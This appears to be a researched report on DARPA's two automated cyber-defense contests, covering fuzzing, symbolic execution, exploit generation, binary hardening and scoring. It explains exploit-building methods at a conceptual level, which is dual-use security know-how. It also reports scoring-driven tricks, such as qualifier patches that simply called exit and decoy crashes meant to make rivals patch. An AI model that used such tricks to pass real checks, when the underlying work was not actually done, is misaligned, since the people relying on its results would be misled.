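# DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge as Tests of Automated Defense

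## What were the two contests, and what competed in them?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has held two computer security contests for automated systems. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. For each, teams of researchers and engineers built a *cyber reasoning system*, a program that finds security flaws in other software, proves that they are real and repairs them. The teams could not intervene once play began.

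DARPA ran both contests to shorten the time between a software flaw's appearance and its repair. DARPA (2016) called finding and closing flaws "effectively artisanal" work and cited estimates that a flaw stays open for ten months on average. Its example was Heartbleed, a bug that went undiscovered in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years and left about half a million secure web servers open to theft. When DARPA (2023) announced the second contest, it shifted the emphasis to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The Linux Foundation had estimated that roughly 80% of modern software stacks, in everything from phones to electrical grids, include such code.

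### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to make the program crash, leak data or run the attacker's code. The buffer overflow is an old and common kind. Suppose a server asks each visitor for a name and sets aside 16 bytes of memory, a buffer, to hold it. The programmer assumed names would be short, so the code copies in whatever the visitor sends without checking its length. A visitor sends 200 characters. The first 16 fill the buffer, and the rest overwrite whatever the program keeps next to it in memory, which may include the address where the program should resume after the copying is done.

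If the extra characters are junk, the program jumps to a meaningless address and crashes. If the visitor has chosen them carefully, the program may jump to instructions the visitor picked, giving the visitor control of the server. An input crafted to do this is called an *exploit*. *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert from the US government agencies CISA and the FBI, lists corrupted data, leaked secrets, crashes and unauthorized code among the possible results, and notes that attackers often use these flaws to first get into an organization's network.

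A *patch* is a change to the program meant to remove the flaw while keeping the program's normal behavior. Here the patch can be a simple check that refuses names that are too long, but the limit is easy to get slightly wrong. The C language marks the end of text with an extra zero byte, so a check that admits names of 16 characters still lets one byte spill over. A patch that refuses every name removes the flaw but makes the server useless. Organizers of a contest in automatic repair have to catch both kinds of bad patch.

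They also need evidence that a reported flaw exists, and both contests called for a *proof of vulnerability*, an input that demonstrates the flaw. In 2016 the input had to be a working exploit that either crashed the program in a controlled way or read data from a protected area of memory. In 2025 it only had to trigger a crash reliably, so the 200 junk characters could have earned points only in 2025.

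### The tools

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs and watching for crashes. *Symbolic execution* treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that drive the program down a chosen path. In its podcast *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, ForAllSecure, the company that won in 2016, compares fuzzing to guessing an answer very quickly and symbolic execution to solving the equation. Suppose the server above asks for a name only after the visitor has sent a particular four-byte code. Each blind guess has about one chance in four billion of hitting the code, whereas a symbolic execution tool can work out the four bytes from the comparison in the program. Drawing on experience in the first contest, Team Shellphish (2017) explained in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that symbolic execution gets past difficult checks but scales poorly to large programs, while fuzzing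 scales well but gets stuck at difficult checks. Shellphish's own system combined the two.

A large codebase may have hundreds of parts and no single entry point for a fuzzer's inputs, so developers write *harnesses*, small programs that each feed those inputs into one part of the code. A fuzzer also needs to detect errors, but an overflow of one byte often has no visible effect. Developers therefore use *sanitizers*, checks that the compiler builds into the program to report errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer, as soon as they happen.

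The last tool did not exist in 2016. A large language model on its own only turns text into more text. A *language-model agent* is such a model in a loop with other software, which carries out each step the model's output calls for, such as searching the code or running the program in a debugger, and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. An agent can therefore propose a patch, try to compile the patched program, and revise the patch if compilation fails.

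### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2014–2016

DARPA modeled its first contest on *capture the flag*, a game in which security experts compete to capture pieces of secret data, called flags, by breaking into the programs that guard them. In the simpler, jeopardy-style version, the organizers set separate puzzles and the teams don't attack each other. In the attack-and-defense version, each team guards its own server, and every server starts with the same flawed programs, so a team that finds a flaw in its own copy has found one in everyone's. It can then patch its own server and attack the others, but it has to act quickly because they may be about to do the same.

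The contest used both versions in turn. DARPA (2015) reported that 104 teams registered in 2014 and that 28 of them got through two dry runs to the qualifying event in June 2015. LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), written by the organizers of the human contest at the DEF CON hacking conference, likened this qualifier to a jeopardy-style game because each system worked only on programs that DARPA supplied. The systems had 24 hours to analyze 131 programs, whereas human players typically got 48 hours for about ten. Together, the 28 systems fixed all 590 flaws that the contest's developers knew about, but this combined total doesn't measure how well any single system did. Seven teams qualified, and each received $750,000 to prepare for the final.

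The final was an attack-and-defense contest held in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, alongside DEF CON. The log in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive records 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours. The official program, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *World’s First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, describes a referee who released new programs during play and constantly tested whether the defended copies still worked. The systems submitted their exploits and patches to the organizers, who launched the attacks and installed the patches, so the systems never interacted directly. Each team could also download its rivals' patched programs and look for holes the patches had left open.

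ForAllSecure, a startup that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, won the $2 million first prize with its system Mayhem. TECHx, a joint team from the software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, won $1 million for second place with Xandra. Shellphish, a group of hackers with roots at the University of California, Santa Barbara, won $750,000 for third place with Mechanical Phish. The other systems in the final were Rubeus, Galactica, Jima and Crspy. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, put the contest's total budget at $55 million.

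### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

DARPA announced the second contest on August 9, 2023, and ran it with ARPA-H, its sister agency for health research. Four AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to let the competitors use their technology. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the contest in *SoK*, for which they examined the code of all seven finalists and the organizers' records. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which also supplied part of the winning team.

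Zhang and colleagues count 42 entrants. Trail of Bits (2024), a New York security company that competed, reported 39 teams in the semifinal, and DARPA (2024) wrote of "nearly 40" systems, so a few entrants probably never submitted one. The semifinal finished in August 2024. Each system worked on the same five open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. The organizers had added *synthetic vulnerabilities* to these projects, flaws they created themselves so that they would know the right answers. DARPA had first planned to advance at most five teams to the final, but it advanced seven and gave each $2 million.

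The finalists then had most of a year to rebuild. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set out three practice rounds from April 2025 and one scored round, which opened on June 26. When the scored round opened, the organizers cut off each team's access to the cloud account where its system was running, and restored it only after the round closed. The systems ran for about 143 hours with nobody operating them.

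DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on August 8, 2025. Team Atlanta won first place and $4 million with its system, Atlantis, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Its members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research, and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. Trail of Bits won $3 million with Buttercup, and Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million with RoboDuck. FuzzingBrain, Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse finished behind them. Artiphishell was the entry from Shellphish, the only team to reach both finals. Prizes over the two years totaled $29.5 million, which, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* page, includes $7 million for small businesses in the opening phase.

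### The two contests side by side

| | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 104 teams registered, 7 finalists | 42 entrants, 7 finalists |
| Final | August 4, 2016; about 9 hours | Scored round from June 26, 2025; about 143 hours |
| Software | Compiled programs on a toy operating system | Source code of real C and Java projects |
| Opposition | Rivals attacked one another | Systems worked in parallel |
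| Methods | Program analysis | Program analysis plus language models |
| First | Mayhem (ForAllSecure), $2 million | Atlantis (Team Atlanta), $4 million |
| Second | Xandra (TECHx), $1 million | Buttercup (Trail of Bits), $3 million |
| Third | Mechanical Phish (Shellphish), $750,000 | RoboDuck (Theori), $1.5 million |

The 2016 systems had to analyze and repair compiled programs, which are strings of machine instructions without the names and comments that make source code readable. But the programs were small, and the organizers had written them for the contest. They ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had also made for the contest, with seven system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system) and no way to store a file. Linux has several hundred system calls. Many of Shellphish's members thought this simplicity was the main thing that made the contest possible.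 The 2025 systems could read the source code, but there was far more of it. The largest project in the final, the network analyzer Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines of code.

The presence of attackers matters more for what the results show about defense. In 2016, a patch went into a running server while six other machines tried to break it, and a failure meant a captured flag. In 2025, a patch had to survive the organizers' tests and, after time ran out, the crash-triggering inputs that other teams had found, but the other systems never saw the patch and had no incentive to defeat it. Because the 2016 software was artificial and the 2025 contest had no attackers, neither tested the defense of real software under active attack, which is the situation on a real network.

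### Narrow systems

Each of these systems did one job, for which DARPA had fixed the form of everything that went in and came out. A 2016 system could submit patches for its own programs, exploits against its rivals' copies, and rules for filtering network traffic. In 2025 a challenge arrived as a structured message over a web interface, and the system could score with four kinds of answer:

- a proof of vulnerability
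- a patch
- a verdict on whether somebody else's bug report was correct
- a bundle linking findings that concerned the same flaw

Each patch had to follow a set format and could change only C or Java source code. The systems had almost no internet access beyond the contest's own interface, approved language models, and whatever they needed to build and run the challenge software.

Much of a security engineer's work falls outside that list. No system had to choose which software deserved attention, persuade a maintainer to accept a fix, or judge whether a patch was safe to install on a hospital's servers. The language models in the 2025 systems were mostly general-purpose commercial products, but the teams set them up for this one task. The models' freedom within it varied widely. Trail of Bits's system, Buttercup, broke the work into fixed steps and called on models only where older tools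 fell short, while Theori's RoboDuck let its agents run much of the process themselves. Both systems still had to produce the same four kinds of answer.

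## How did the 2016 machines find, exploit and patch flaws?

The 2016 finalists worked on 32-bit programs compiled for DECREE, DARPA's toy operating system, whose simplicity mattered most for symbolic execution. A symbolic execution tool steps through a program's instructions using formulas where a real processor would use numbers. It also needs a model of what each system call does, and programmers have to write these models one at a time. DECREE has only seven system calls: one ends the program, two send and receive data, one waits for data, two allocate and free memory, and one supplies random numbers. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi et al., 2018), the Shellphish team's journal article on its system, says this spared the teams a great deal of tedious engineering.

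The programs were convenient in other ways. Each was self-contained, with no outside libraries to analyze. DARPA barred the programmers from writing machine instructions by hand, so nearly all the code came from one compiler, usually with optimizations switched off. Sample programs that Team Shellphish recompiled with heavy optimization were much harder to analyze and to patch without breaking them. In GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, a member of the Xandra team says DECREE was also safer, because a hacking machine built for it would be useless if it escaped.

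### Finding a crash

Mechanical Phish, Shellphish's system, is the best documented of the seven because the team published its code and long accounts of how it worked. It began its search for flaws with American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free fuzzer that all the finalists used. AFL makes random changes to inputs and records every jump from one stretch of code to another that each input causes. If an input causes a jump that AFL has not recorded before, AFL keeps that input and mutates it further. It can therefore build up valid input piece by piece for a program whose input format nobody has described to it.

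Fuzzing stalls when a check gives no sign that a guess is close. The slides for Driller, the tool Shellphish built to get past such checks, show a program that reads a number and prints "You win!" if it lies between 10 and 100. After a few random tries (1, 593, 183, 4, 498), the fuzzer hits 48 and wins. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) calls such input *general* because many values work. In a second version of the program, the square of the number must equal 152,399,025. This requires *specific* input, since only 12,345 works, and 12,344 fails in exactly the same way as 7. A symbolic execution tool extracts the equation from the program and passes it to a constraint solver, which returns 12,345.

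The solver can't do the whole job because of *path explosion*. Each branch in a program can double the number of paths through it, so thirty independent branches allow about a billion paths. Driller therefore leaves most of the exploring to the fuzzer and uses symbolic execution only at the checks where the fuzzer is stuck. Stephens and colleagues illustrate this with a program that reads a configuration file, which must contain a *magic number*, a fixed value that identifies its format.

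1. The fuzzer explores the code that parses the file and gets stuck at the comparison with the magic number.
2. Driller traces the fuzzer's inputs symbolically. At first it holds every byte to the value the fuzzer used, so there is only one path to follow. At the comparison it lifts that restriction and has the solver find bytes that take the untried branch.
3. The fuzzer resumes from the new input, which now contains the right magic number. It explores the code behind the check until it gets stuck again, at a comparison with a list of setting names.
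4. A second symbolic pass recovers two of the names, "set_option" and "crashstring". The latter leads straight to the bug.

On 126 programs from the 2015 qualifier, Driller found as many flaws as the qualifier's top-scoring team had, in the same amount of time. Its symbolic execution produced useful new inputs for only 13 of the 41 programs on which its fuzzer, AFL, got stuck.

DECREE programs could also draw random numbers, so a program might behave differently on two runs with the same input and interfere with fuzzing. Shellphish made the random-number call return constants during fuzzing, which left the exploit stage to handle the real randomness.

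The most celebrated find of the final was Crackaddr, DARPA's recreation of an old overflow in the code that the mail server Sendmail used to parse addresses. That code kept a running limit on how much more text it could copy. Certain pairs of brackets raised the limit slightly by mistake, so an input had to repeat the pattern many times to cause an overflow. Each repetition multiplies the paths that a symbolic execution tool has to explore. Defense One's *Artificial Intelligence Just Changed the Future of Information Security* (2016) reported that Mechanical Phish found the flaw. Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, said that papers as late as 2015 described even a much-shortened version as beyond any machine. "A machine solved it live in its compiled form," Walker said. But the program was a small one written for DECREE, so the result doesn't show that Mechanical Phish could have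 found the flaw inside Sendmail.

### Turning a crash into an exploit

DARPA set exact conditions for the two types of exploit it accepted in the final:

- **Type 1, control of the processor.** The exploit had to crash the program with chosen values in two registers, the processor's small internal stores. One was the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and the other could be any general-purpose register. The exploit had to control at least 20 of the 32 bits in each.
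- **Type 2, a leak of secret memory.** The exploit had to read four consecutive bytes from the *flag page*, a 4,096-byte region that the operating system filled with random data.

For Type 1, an exchange between the exploit and the organizers' equipment set the values at the time of the attack, so a team couldn't write them into the exploit beforehand. A random crash would set 20 bits of the instruction pointer to the right values about once in a million tries.

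When a program crashed, Mechanical Phish determined which registers and parts of memory the input controlled at that moment, but did not try to work out the cause. Its fastest tool, PovFuzzer, changed the crashing input one byte at a time and watched which bytes appeared in the instruction pointer. This failed whenever the program first did arithmetic on the input, such as multiplying it.

For harder cases the system used Rex, which retraced the crash symbolically. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues work through an overflow of a 20-byte name buffer that has a function's *return address*, the place where the program should resume afterwards, right behind it. The fuzzer sends a long string of A's, and the program crashes when it tries to resume at an address made of four A's. Rex's trace shows that the instruction pointer now equals bytes 20 to 23 of the input, counting from zero. Rex then adds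 two constraints:

- bytes 0 to 19 must equal a short piece of attack code
- bytes 20 to 23 must equal the address of byte 0

The solver combines these with every condition the input had to meet along the way, and its solution is the exploit. When the program reads this input, the function returns into the attack code. Rex had other techniques for other crashes. For example, if the input controlled an address the program was about to read from, Rex could point that address at the flag page and check whether the program output the secret.

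Some programs required a new response on each run. One might print "Solve the equation: 6329*4291" and continue only after receiving 27157739. Rex looked for conditions that involved both the input and random data. Shellphish also included a small constraint solver in every exploit, so it could read the program's output during the attack and compute the right reply.

A program can leak data without crashing, for example by reading past the end of a buffer and printing whatever lies there. Searching the output for flag bytes misses leaks where the program scrambles the bytes first, a trick the challenge authors seemed to like. A third tool, Colorguard, therefore treated the contents of the flag page as unknown and everything else as ordinary data. If the output depended on flag bytes, Colorguard used the solver to check whether an attacker could recover four consecutive ones from the output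 alone.

Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but exploited only 15 of the final's 82 *challenge sets*, each made up of one program or a few that worked together. That was still more than any rival. Bugs in Mechanical Phish caused some of the missed exploits. For example, a stray line of test code switched off PovFuzzer for every challenge set with more than one program, and the team never identified some scheduling faults. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also blame the method, which they call a "bag of techniques". A human attacker will often use other features of a program to arrange its memory before triggering the flaw. Mechanical Phish could not do that, so it depended on the fuzzer producing a crash in which the memory already happened to be arranged suitably.

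### Patches for the qualifier

The 2015 qualifier had rewarded a different kind of patch. Any crash counted as a successful attack, and the rest of a system's score for each program was multiplied by a defense score between zero and one. A system therefore earned nothing for a program without a working patch, however many flaws it had found there. Team Shellphish later examined the published patches and found that at least one finalist's system had replaced crashing instructions with a call to exit. The organizers awarded defense points because the program no longer crashed, even though the patch could disable a working part of it. The 590 flaws that the qualifier's systems fixed between them may include some "fixed" in this way.

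Shellphish had a gentler version, CGrex, which replayed the crashing input to find the instruction at fault. Just before that instruction, it added a check on whether the memory about to be accessed was available. The program exited only if it wasn't, so ordinary users would notice nothing. CGrex repeated this until none of the known inputs caused a crash, but it left the underlying mistake in the program.

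When Shellphish had found no crash in a program, it used a tool called Fidget, which could insert thousands of bytes of unused space between a function's variables so that an overflow would spill into that space. This worked because the organizers tested patches against a fixed set of attacks written for the original programs, and nobody could lengthen an attack in response. Mechanical Phish's predecessor crashed 42 of the qualifier's programs but prevented crashes in 49, so general changes to a program can evidently block attacks on flaws that a system has never found.

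### Hardening in the final

In the final, a patched program could crash as long as no rival controlled the crash or read the secret memory. Shellphish designed its patching tool, Patcherex, around this rule. Patcherex applied *hardening*, a set of general changes that make many kinds of flaw difficult to exploit, without using the rest of the system's findings about a particular flaw.

One change encrypted return addresses. At startup, the patched program picked a random number *n*. At the start of each protected function, added code combined the return address *r* with *n* by exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), an operation that undoes itself when applied twice. Just before the function ended, more added code applied *n* again:

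(*r* ⊕ *n*) ⊕ *n* = *r*

A normal function call still returns to *r*. But if an attacker has overwritten the stored value with an address *a*, the program jumps to *a* ⊕ *n*. The attacker can't predict that address and so can't choose where the program goes. The buffer still overflows, and the program will probably crash.

Other changes covered other routes:

- **Control-flow checks.** Some jumps go to an address that the program computes as it runs. Before each of these, added code checked that the address was in use and lay where program code normally sits. It also rejected addresses where attackers often start when they string together fragments of a program's own code.
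- **Cleared stack variables.** If any path through a function could read a variable before writing to it, the patch set the variable to zero first, so that no leftover data could leak or do harm.
- **Output checks.** The patched program refused to send any four consecutive bytes of the flag page, even one byte at a time.

All this slows a program down, so Patcherex left some functions without encrypted return addresses. It skipped any function that more than five others called, on the guess that such common utilities were unlikely to contain bugs and that protecting them would slow the program too much. Hardening also didn't stop an overflow from one variable into its neighbor if it ended before the return address. Fidget might have helped with that, but the team found a serious bug in it at the last minute and left it out.

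Shellphish had also planned targeted patches, which would have repaired the particular flaw that the system had found. Team Shellphish says it dropped them because it was short of people and worried about replacing the same program too often, since each replacement took that program out of play for a round. A hardened version could go out once, before the system had found anything, whereas a targeted patch would have to wait for a discovery, and a later discovery might require another patch. Hardening left the flaws in place, so on a real server, an attacker who only wanted to knock the service offline could still have used many of them.

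### Rewriting a compiled program

Adding code to a compiled program is awkward because its instructions refer to one another by address and have no gaps between them. Patcherex had two ways to do it.

The *detour* method leaves the program where it is and overwrites an instruction with a jump to a new area. That area holds the added code, a copy of whatever the jump overwrote, and a second jump back to the program. Little can go wrong, but the extra jumps make the program slower and bigger.

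The *reassembler* turns the whole program back into assembly language, a readable form of machine code, inserts the new code where it belongs and builds the program again. The resulting program is faster, but everything in it has moved, so the tool has to update every address. In compiled code, an address is a number like any other. The value 134,512,899 could be the location of an instruction or a quantity in a calculation. If the tool mistakes a quantity for an address and changes it, the program breaks. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say that their tool distinguished the two well on small programs but offered no guarantee, and they doubted it would give satisfactory results on large, real ones.

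DARPA deducted points only when a patch added more than 5% to running time, 5% to memory use or 20% to file size, and it kept the formula for larger penalties secret. Shellphish tried to offset the time that hardening added by applying some optimizations the compiler had left out, and says its patches often had no overall overhead as a result. Each program also carried the same PDF file and code that read every byte of it at startup, apparently to reward tools that could safely remove it.

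Mechanical Phish built up to three versions of each program: one with detours, one reassembled, and one reassembled and optimized. It preferred the optimized version, which was the fastest but also the most likely to be broken. In trials before the final, fewer than 2% of patches had broken a program or slowed it unacceptably, so the team checked only that patched programs could run without crashing on a few fixed inputs, such as the letter B and some blank lines. In the final, the system produced patches for 78 of the 82 challenge sets. It had to withdraw more than a fifth of these, 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they made it too slow.

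### Mayhem

ForAllSecure's Mayhem tested its patches more thoroughly. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018), the company's chief executive, writes that Mayhem began generating inputs as soon as a program arrived and recorded how the original program handled them. It replayed these inputs against every candidate patch to see whether the behavior or speed had changed. Mayhem had several patches to choose from for each program, all of which started from hardening much like Shellphish's. When it found a crash, it could also rewrite the surrounding code to add a safety check, the kind of targeted patching that Shellphish had given up on.

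Mayhem then had to decide whether to use a patch at all. If the best one added 5% overhead, the unpatched program might score better, unless somebody seemed to be attacking it. Leaving a known flaw in place made sense under DARPA's scoring, though it would seem strange to a company responsible for a real server.

On the offensive side, Mayhem predated the contest. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) introduced it as a symbolic execution tool that backed every bug report with a working exploit. In one study, the Carnegie Mellon researchers ran it on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, for about five minutes each. It found 13,875 bugs and produced 250 exploits that opened a command line on the machine. Symbolic execution could therefore find bugs in real software before DECREE existed, but in this study it yielded an exploit for fewer than one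 program in a hundred.

The team added a fuzzer called Murphy for the contest. Defense One describes the two tools as running together and sharing a database of inputs that had reached new code. Murphy quickly found shallow bugs, while the symbolic tool could get deeper but was too slow to explore everything it reached. The symbolic tool prioritized paths that contained any programming mistake, even a harmless one, because another mistake was likely to be nearby. Brumley reports that fuzzing found 67% of the system's bugs and symbolic execution found 33%. That split understates the symbolic tool's contribution, because it often reached a promising area first and the fuzzer then found the bug there.

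### Xandra

Xandra combined AFL with Grace, GrammaTech's own symbolic execution engine. According to GrammaTech, Xandra's fuzzers could carry out 1.8 million operations a second, and the team put particular effort into choosing their inputs. DARPA gave each system a recording of the network traffic to its programs, most of it from simulated ordinary users. The recorded conversations were excellent starting points for a fuzzer because they already reached deep into a program, but each program had thousands of them and most were repetitive. Xandra ran each one through a modified copy of AFL and passed it on to the fuzzers only if it reached new code.

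Many recordings failed when replayed because the program had given the original user a random login code. In GrammaTech's example, a user says hello, receives the code 5CF98744 and has to send it back. On replay, the program issues 49F589F7 instead and rejects the old code, so nothing after the login runs. Xandra looked for strings that appeared in both sides of the recorded conversation but not in the program's new output. It then tried replacing them with pieces of the new output until the replay got further. Shellphish had avoided the problem in fuzzing by removing the randomness. The Xandra team thought some rivals had better technology for building exploits, but that Xandra was unusually fast when it did find an exploit.

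Xandra was strongest in defense, and *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), a talk by a University of Virginia computer scientist who was on the team, ranks it first of the seven in security. Like Mayhem, it used both hardening and *point patches* at places where it had confirmed a crash. Its main hardening technique placed a one-byte marker after every function call. Before a function returned, added code checked for the marker at the return address and shut the program down if it was missing. An attacker could still have sent the program to another marked place, so the check was looser than encryption with a secret number. To save time, Xandra left out the check wherever it could prove mathematically that a jump was safe.

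Davidson counts only one case in the final in which a rival got past these defenses, on one challenge set and for a single round. Xandra lost flags on 14 challenge sets, so nearly all of those losses must have come while it was running programs that did not yet have the defenses needed to stop the attack.

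## Did active defense pay in the 2016 final?

Active defense was not worthwhile for five of the seven systems, which each scored fewer points than a machine would have earned by connecting to the game and then doing nothing. Xandra, the system with the strongest defenses, would have beaten that idle machine by little more than 1%, and the winner, Mayhem, patched only ten programs. These results were due partly to the quality of the patches and partly to the way DARPA kept score.

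### The score for one program in one round

The final ran in rounds of at least five minutes, usually with 15 challenge sets in play (called programs here for short). In every round, each system received a separate score for each program:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

- *Availability* ran from 0 to 1. The organizers held thousands of ordinary test conversations with the program and checked how many still worked and how much time and memory they took. The worse of the two results, for function and for performance, became the availability score.
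- *Security* was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any rival did.
- *Evaluation* was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system's own exploit hit.

Suppose a system's patch lowered availability to 0.9, nobody broke in, and its exploit worked against two of the six rivals. It would score 100 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.33, or about 240 of a possible 400 points. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) explains that the formula's designers multiplied the three terms so that no system would win by excelling at only one.

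After a system submitted a patch, its copy of the program went offline for the next round, with an availability of zero. Changing a network filter brought the same penalty. Filters also slowed programs down by amounts the teams couldn't measure beforehand, and according to Team Shellphish, only two of the seven teams used them.

In each round, a system that launched no attacks earned 200 points for a working program that nobody exploited, 100 for a working program that somebody exploited, and none for a program that was offline. It therefore lost twice as many points when a program was offline for a round as when the program was exploited.

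### When a patch was worth its downtime

A simplified calculation, which does not come from DARPA or the teams, gives a rough idea of when a patch paid for itself. Suppose a program has *n* rounds left in the game. If the system leaves it alone, there is a probability *p* that rivals will exploit it in every one of those rounds, and otherwise nobody will exploit it at all. Suppose also that the patch is perfect, so it stops every exploit and slows nothing down, and that the system has no exploit of its own for this program. The average scores are then:

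- without the patch: 200*n* − 100*np*
- with the patch: 200(*n* − 1), because one round scores zero
- gain from patching: 100*np* − 200

Patching raises a team's score only if *np* is greater than 2. DARPA guaranteed that a new program would stay in play for at least ten rounds, and with ten rounds left, *p* has to exceed 20%. A working exploit doesn't change this threshold if it hits the same number of rivals in every round, because it multiplies the team's scores with and without the patch by the same factor.

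If a patch reduces availability to *a* for the rest of the program's life, the value of *p* above which patching is worthwhile rises to 2(1 − *a*(*n* − 1)/*n*).

| Rounds left | Needed *p*, perfect patch | Needed *p*, availability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 73% |
| 5 | 40% | 48% |
| 10 | 20% | 29% |
| 17 | 12% | 21% |

The last row is close to the average in the final, where a program stayed in play for about 17 rounds. Real conditions were less favorable to patching than those in the model. Attacks often began partway through a program's time in play, so an early patch could prevent fewer bad rounds, and some patches failed to stop the attack.

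Shellphish made a similar calculation before the contest but overestimated *p*. The systems in the qualifier had crashed about 70% of the programs, and the team assumed that rivals would exploit a similar share in the final. With ten rounds left, a *p* of 70% makes a perfect patch worth 500 points, so the team set Mechanical Phish to patch everything, normally in a program's second round. Price and colleagues report that the seven systems together exploited only 20 of the 82 programs, or 24%. At that rate, the same patch gains 44 points, and a slight slowdown would turn the gain into a loss.

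ForAllSecure expected fewer exploits and made Mayhem more selective about patching. Alex Rebert, who led the team, says in ForAllSecure's podcast that the ideal strategy would be to see one round into the future. Mayhem instead relied on clues such as how quickly it found a bug. If it found one within seconds of receiving a program, rivals would probably find it too, so a patch was likely to be worthwhile. The team also tried to make rivals patch needlessly. When Mayhem could crash a program but not exploit it, it launched the crash against rivals anyway. The team hoped the other system would mistake the crash for a real attack and patch its program, taking it offline for a round.

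### Seven totals and an idle machine

DARPA published every system's score in every round and the result of every exploit, which is enough to estimate what an idle machine would have scored. For each program in each round, the machine receives 100 points if any exploit succeeded against any system, assuming it would also have worked on an unpatched copy, and 200 points if none succeeded. The total for the whole game is 258,500 points.

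The table compares the seven totals with that figure and adds the rankings that Davidson, of the Xandra team, gave for each part of the score.

| System | Total score | Compared with idling | Security rank | Attack rank | Availability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Idle machine (estimate) | 258,500 | | | | |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
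| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

A system could score the maximum of 568,800 points only by exploiting all six rivals on every program in every round while losing no points itself. Mayhem scored 47% of the maximum. An idle machine would have placed third and won $750,000.

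The estimate has two weaknesses. It relies on the organizers' round scores, which were not recomputed, and it misses any exploit that a system launched only after all its rivals had patched. Such an exploit failed against every rival, so the estimate doesn't count it, but it would have worked on the idle machine, whose true score would therefore be lower than estimated. Team Shellphish considered the related possibility that systems held exploits back because their rivals had patched, but thought it unlikely to matter much because Mayhem had left most of its programs unpatched.

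Shellphish made its own estimate under the harsher assumption that once an exploit had worked against any competitor, it would work against the idle machine in every later round in which that program was in play. The idle machine would still have finished third, with 255,678 points, but only 1,226 points ahead of Mechanical Phish.

That margin is smaller than the error in DARPA's measurements. No patch could be running in a program's first round, so all seven systems should have had the same availability then. Team Shellphish found that their average availability in those rounds ranged from 0.9985 for Jima to 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish. The estimate of 258,500 uses an availability of 1 for the idle machine in every round. With Mechanical Phish's 0.9824 instead, the idle machine would have scored about 254,000 and come fourth. Its exact rank is therefore unreliable, but no plausible correction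 moves it far from the middle of the field.

An idle system's score also depended on how many exploits the others launched. If all seven systems had sat idle, there would have been no exploits, and each would have scored 284,400. That is more than the winner got, even though every server would still have had its original flaws.

### Where the defenders lost their points

The defenses did stop attacks. Exploits succeeded against at least one system in 259 of the game's 1,422 program-rounds (one program in one round), and an unpatched machine would have been exploited in roughly that many. According to Team Shellphish, Xandra lost flags in only 61 program-rounds and Mechanical Phish in 68. The comparison slightly overstates how well both defended, since a system never faces its own exploits, but they still kept rivals out most of the time on programs those rivals knew how to break.

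Five of the seven systems in the 2016 final lost more points through defense than they gained. Davidson divided the effect of each system's defense between programs that somebody exploited during the final and programs that nobody did, though he gives no formula. Xandra gained 15,071 points on the exploited programs and lost 13,441 on the rest. Mechanical Phish gained 13,162 and lost 25,308. Mayhem gained only 8,849 but lost just 477. It ranked sixth of seven in security, yet it had the largest net gain from defense because it rarely patched a program that nobody was going to attack. Together, the seven systems gained about 49,000 points on exploited programs and lost about 114,000 on the others.

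Mechanical Phish both lost and gained points through active defense. In round 2 (counting from 0), many of its first programs were offline for patching, and it scored 850 points when an idle machine would have scored 2,600. By round 6 it was scoring nearly 400 points a round more than an idle machine would have, partly from its own exploits. But it kept patching as new programs arrived. A timing bug made it submit several versions of some patches, and it made 107 submissions in all. Team Shellphish estimates that it lost around 17,000 points from downtime alone.

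Mechanical Phish's worst stretch began when it patched one program in round 39. The measured performance of all its other patched programs then fell sharply, although they had not changed. The system was set to restore the original program whenever a patch performed badly, so it withdrew all its running patches and took another round of downtime for each. Over rounds 40 to 42 it scored 4,892 points less than an idle machine would have, which is more than its whole deficit at the end of the game. Two other teams told Shellphish that they had suffered from the same kind of interference between programs.

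Patching everything could still have raised a machine's score. The 82 programs averaged 3.2 rounds each with a successful exploit (259 in total), above the break-even point of two. By the same simplified arithmetic, a machine that launched no attacks but put a perfect patch on every program as soon as it arrived would have scored 268,000, enough for second place. But if the patches had reduced average availability below about 96.5%, the machine would have scored higher by staying idle. Mechanical Phish had to withdraw more than a fifth of its patches.

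### Mayhem won after it had stopped playing

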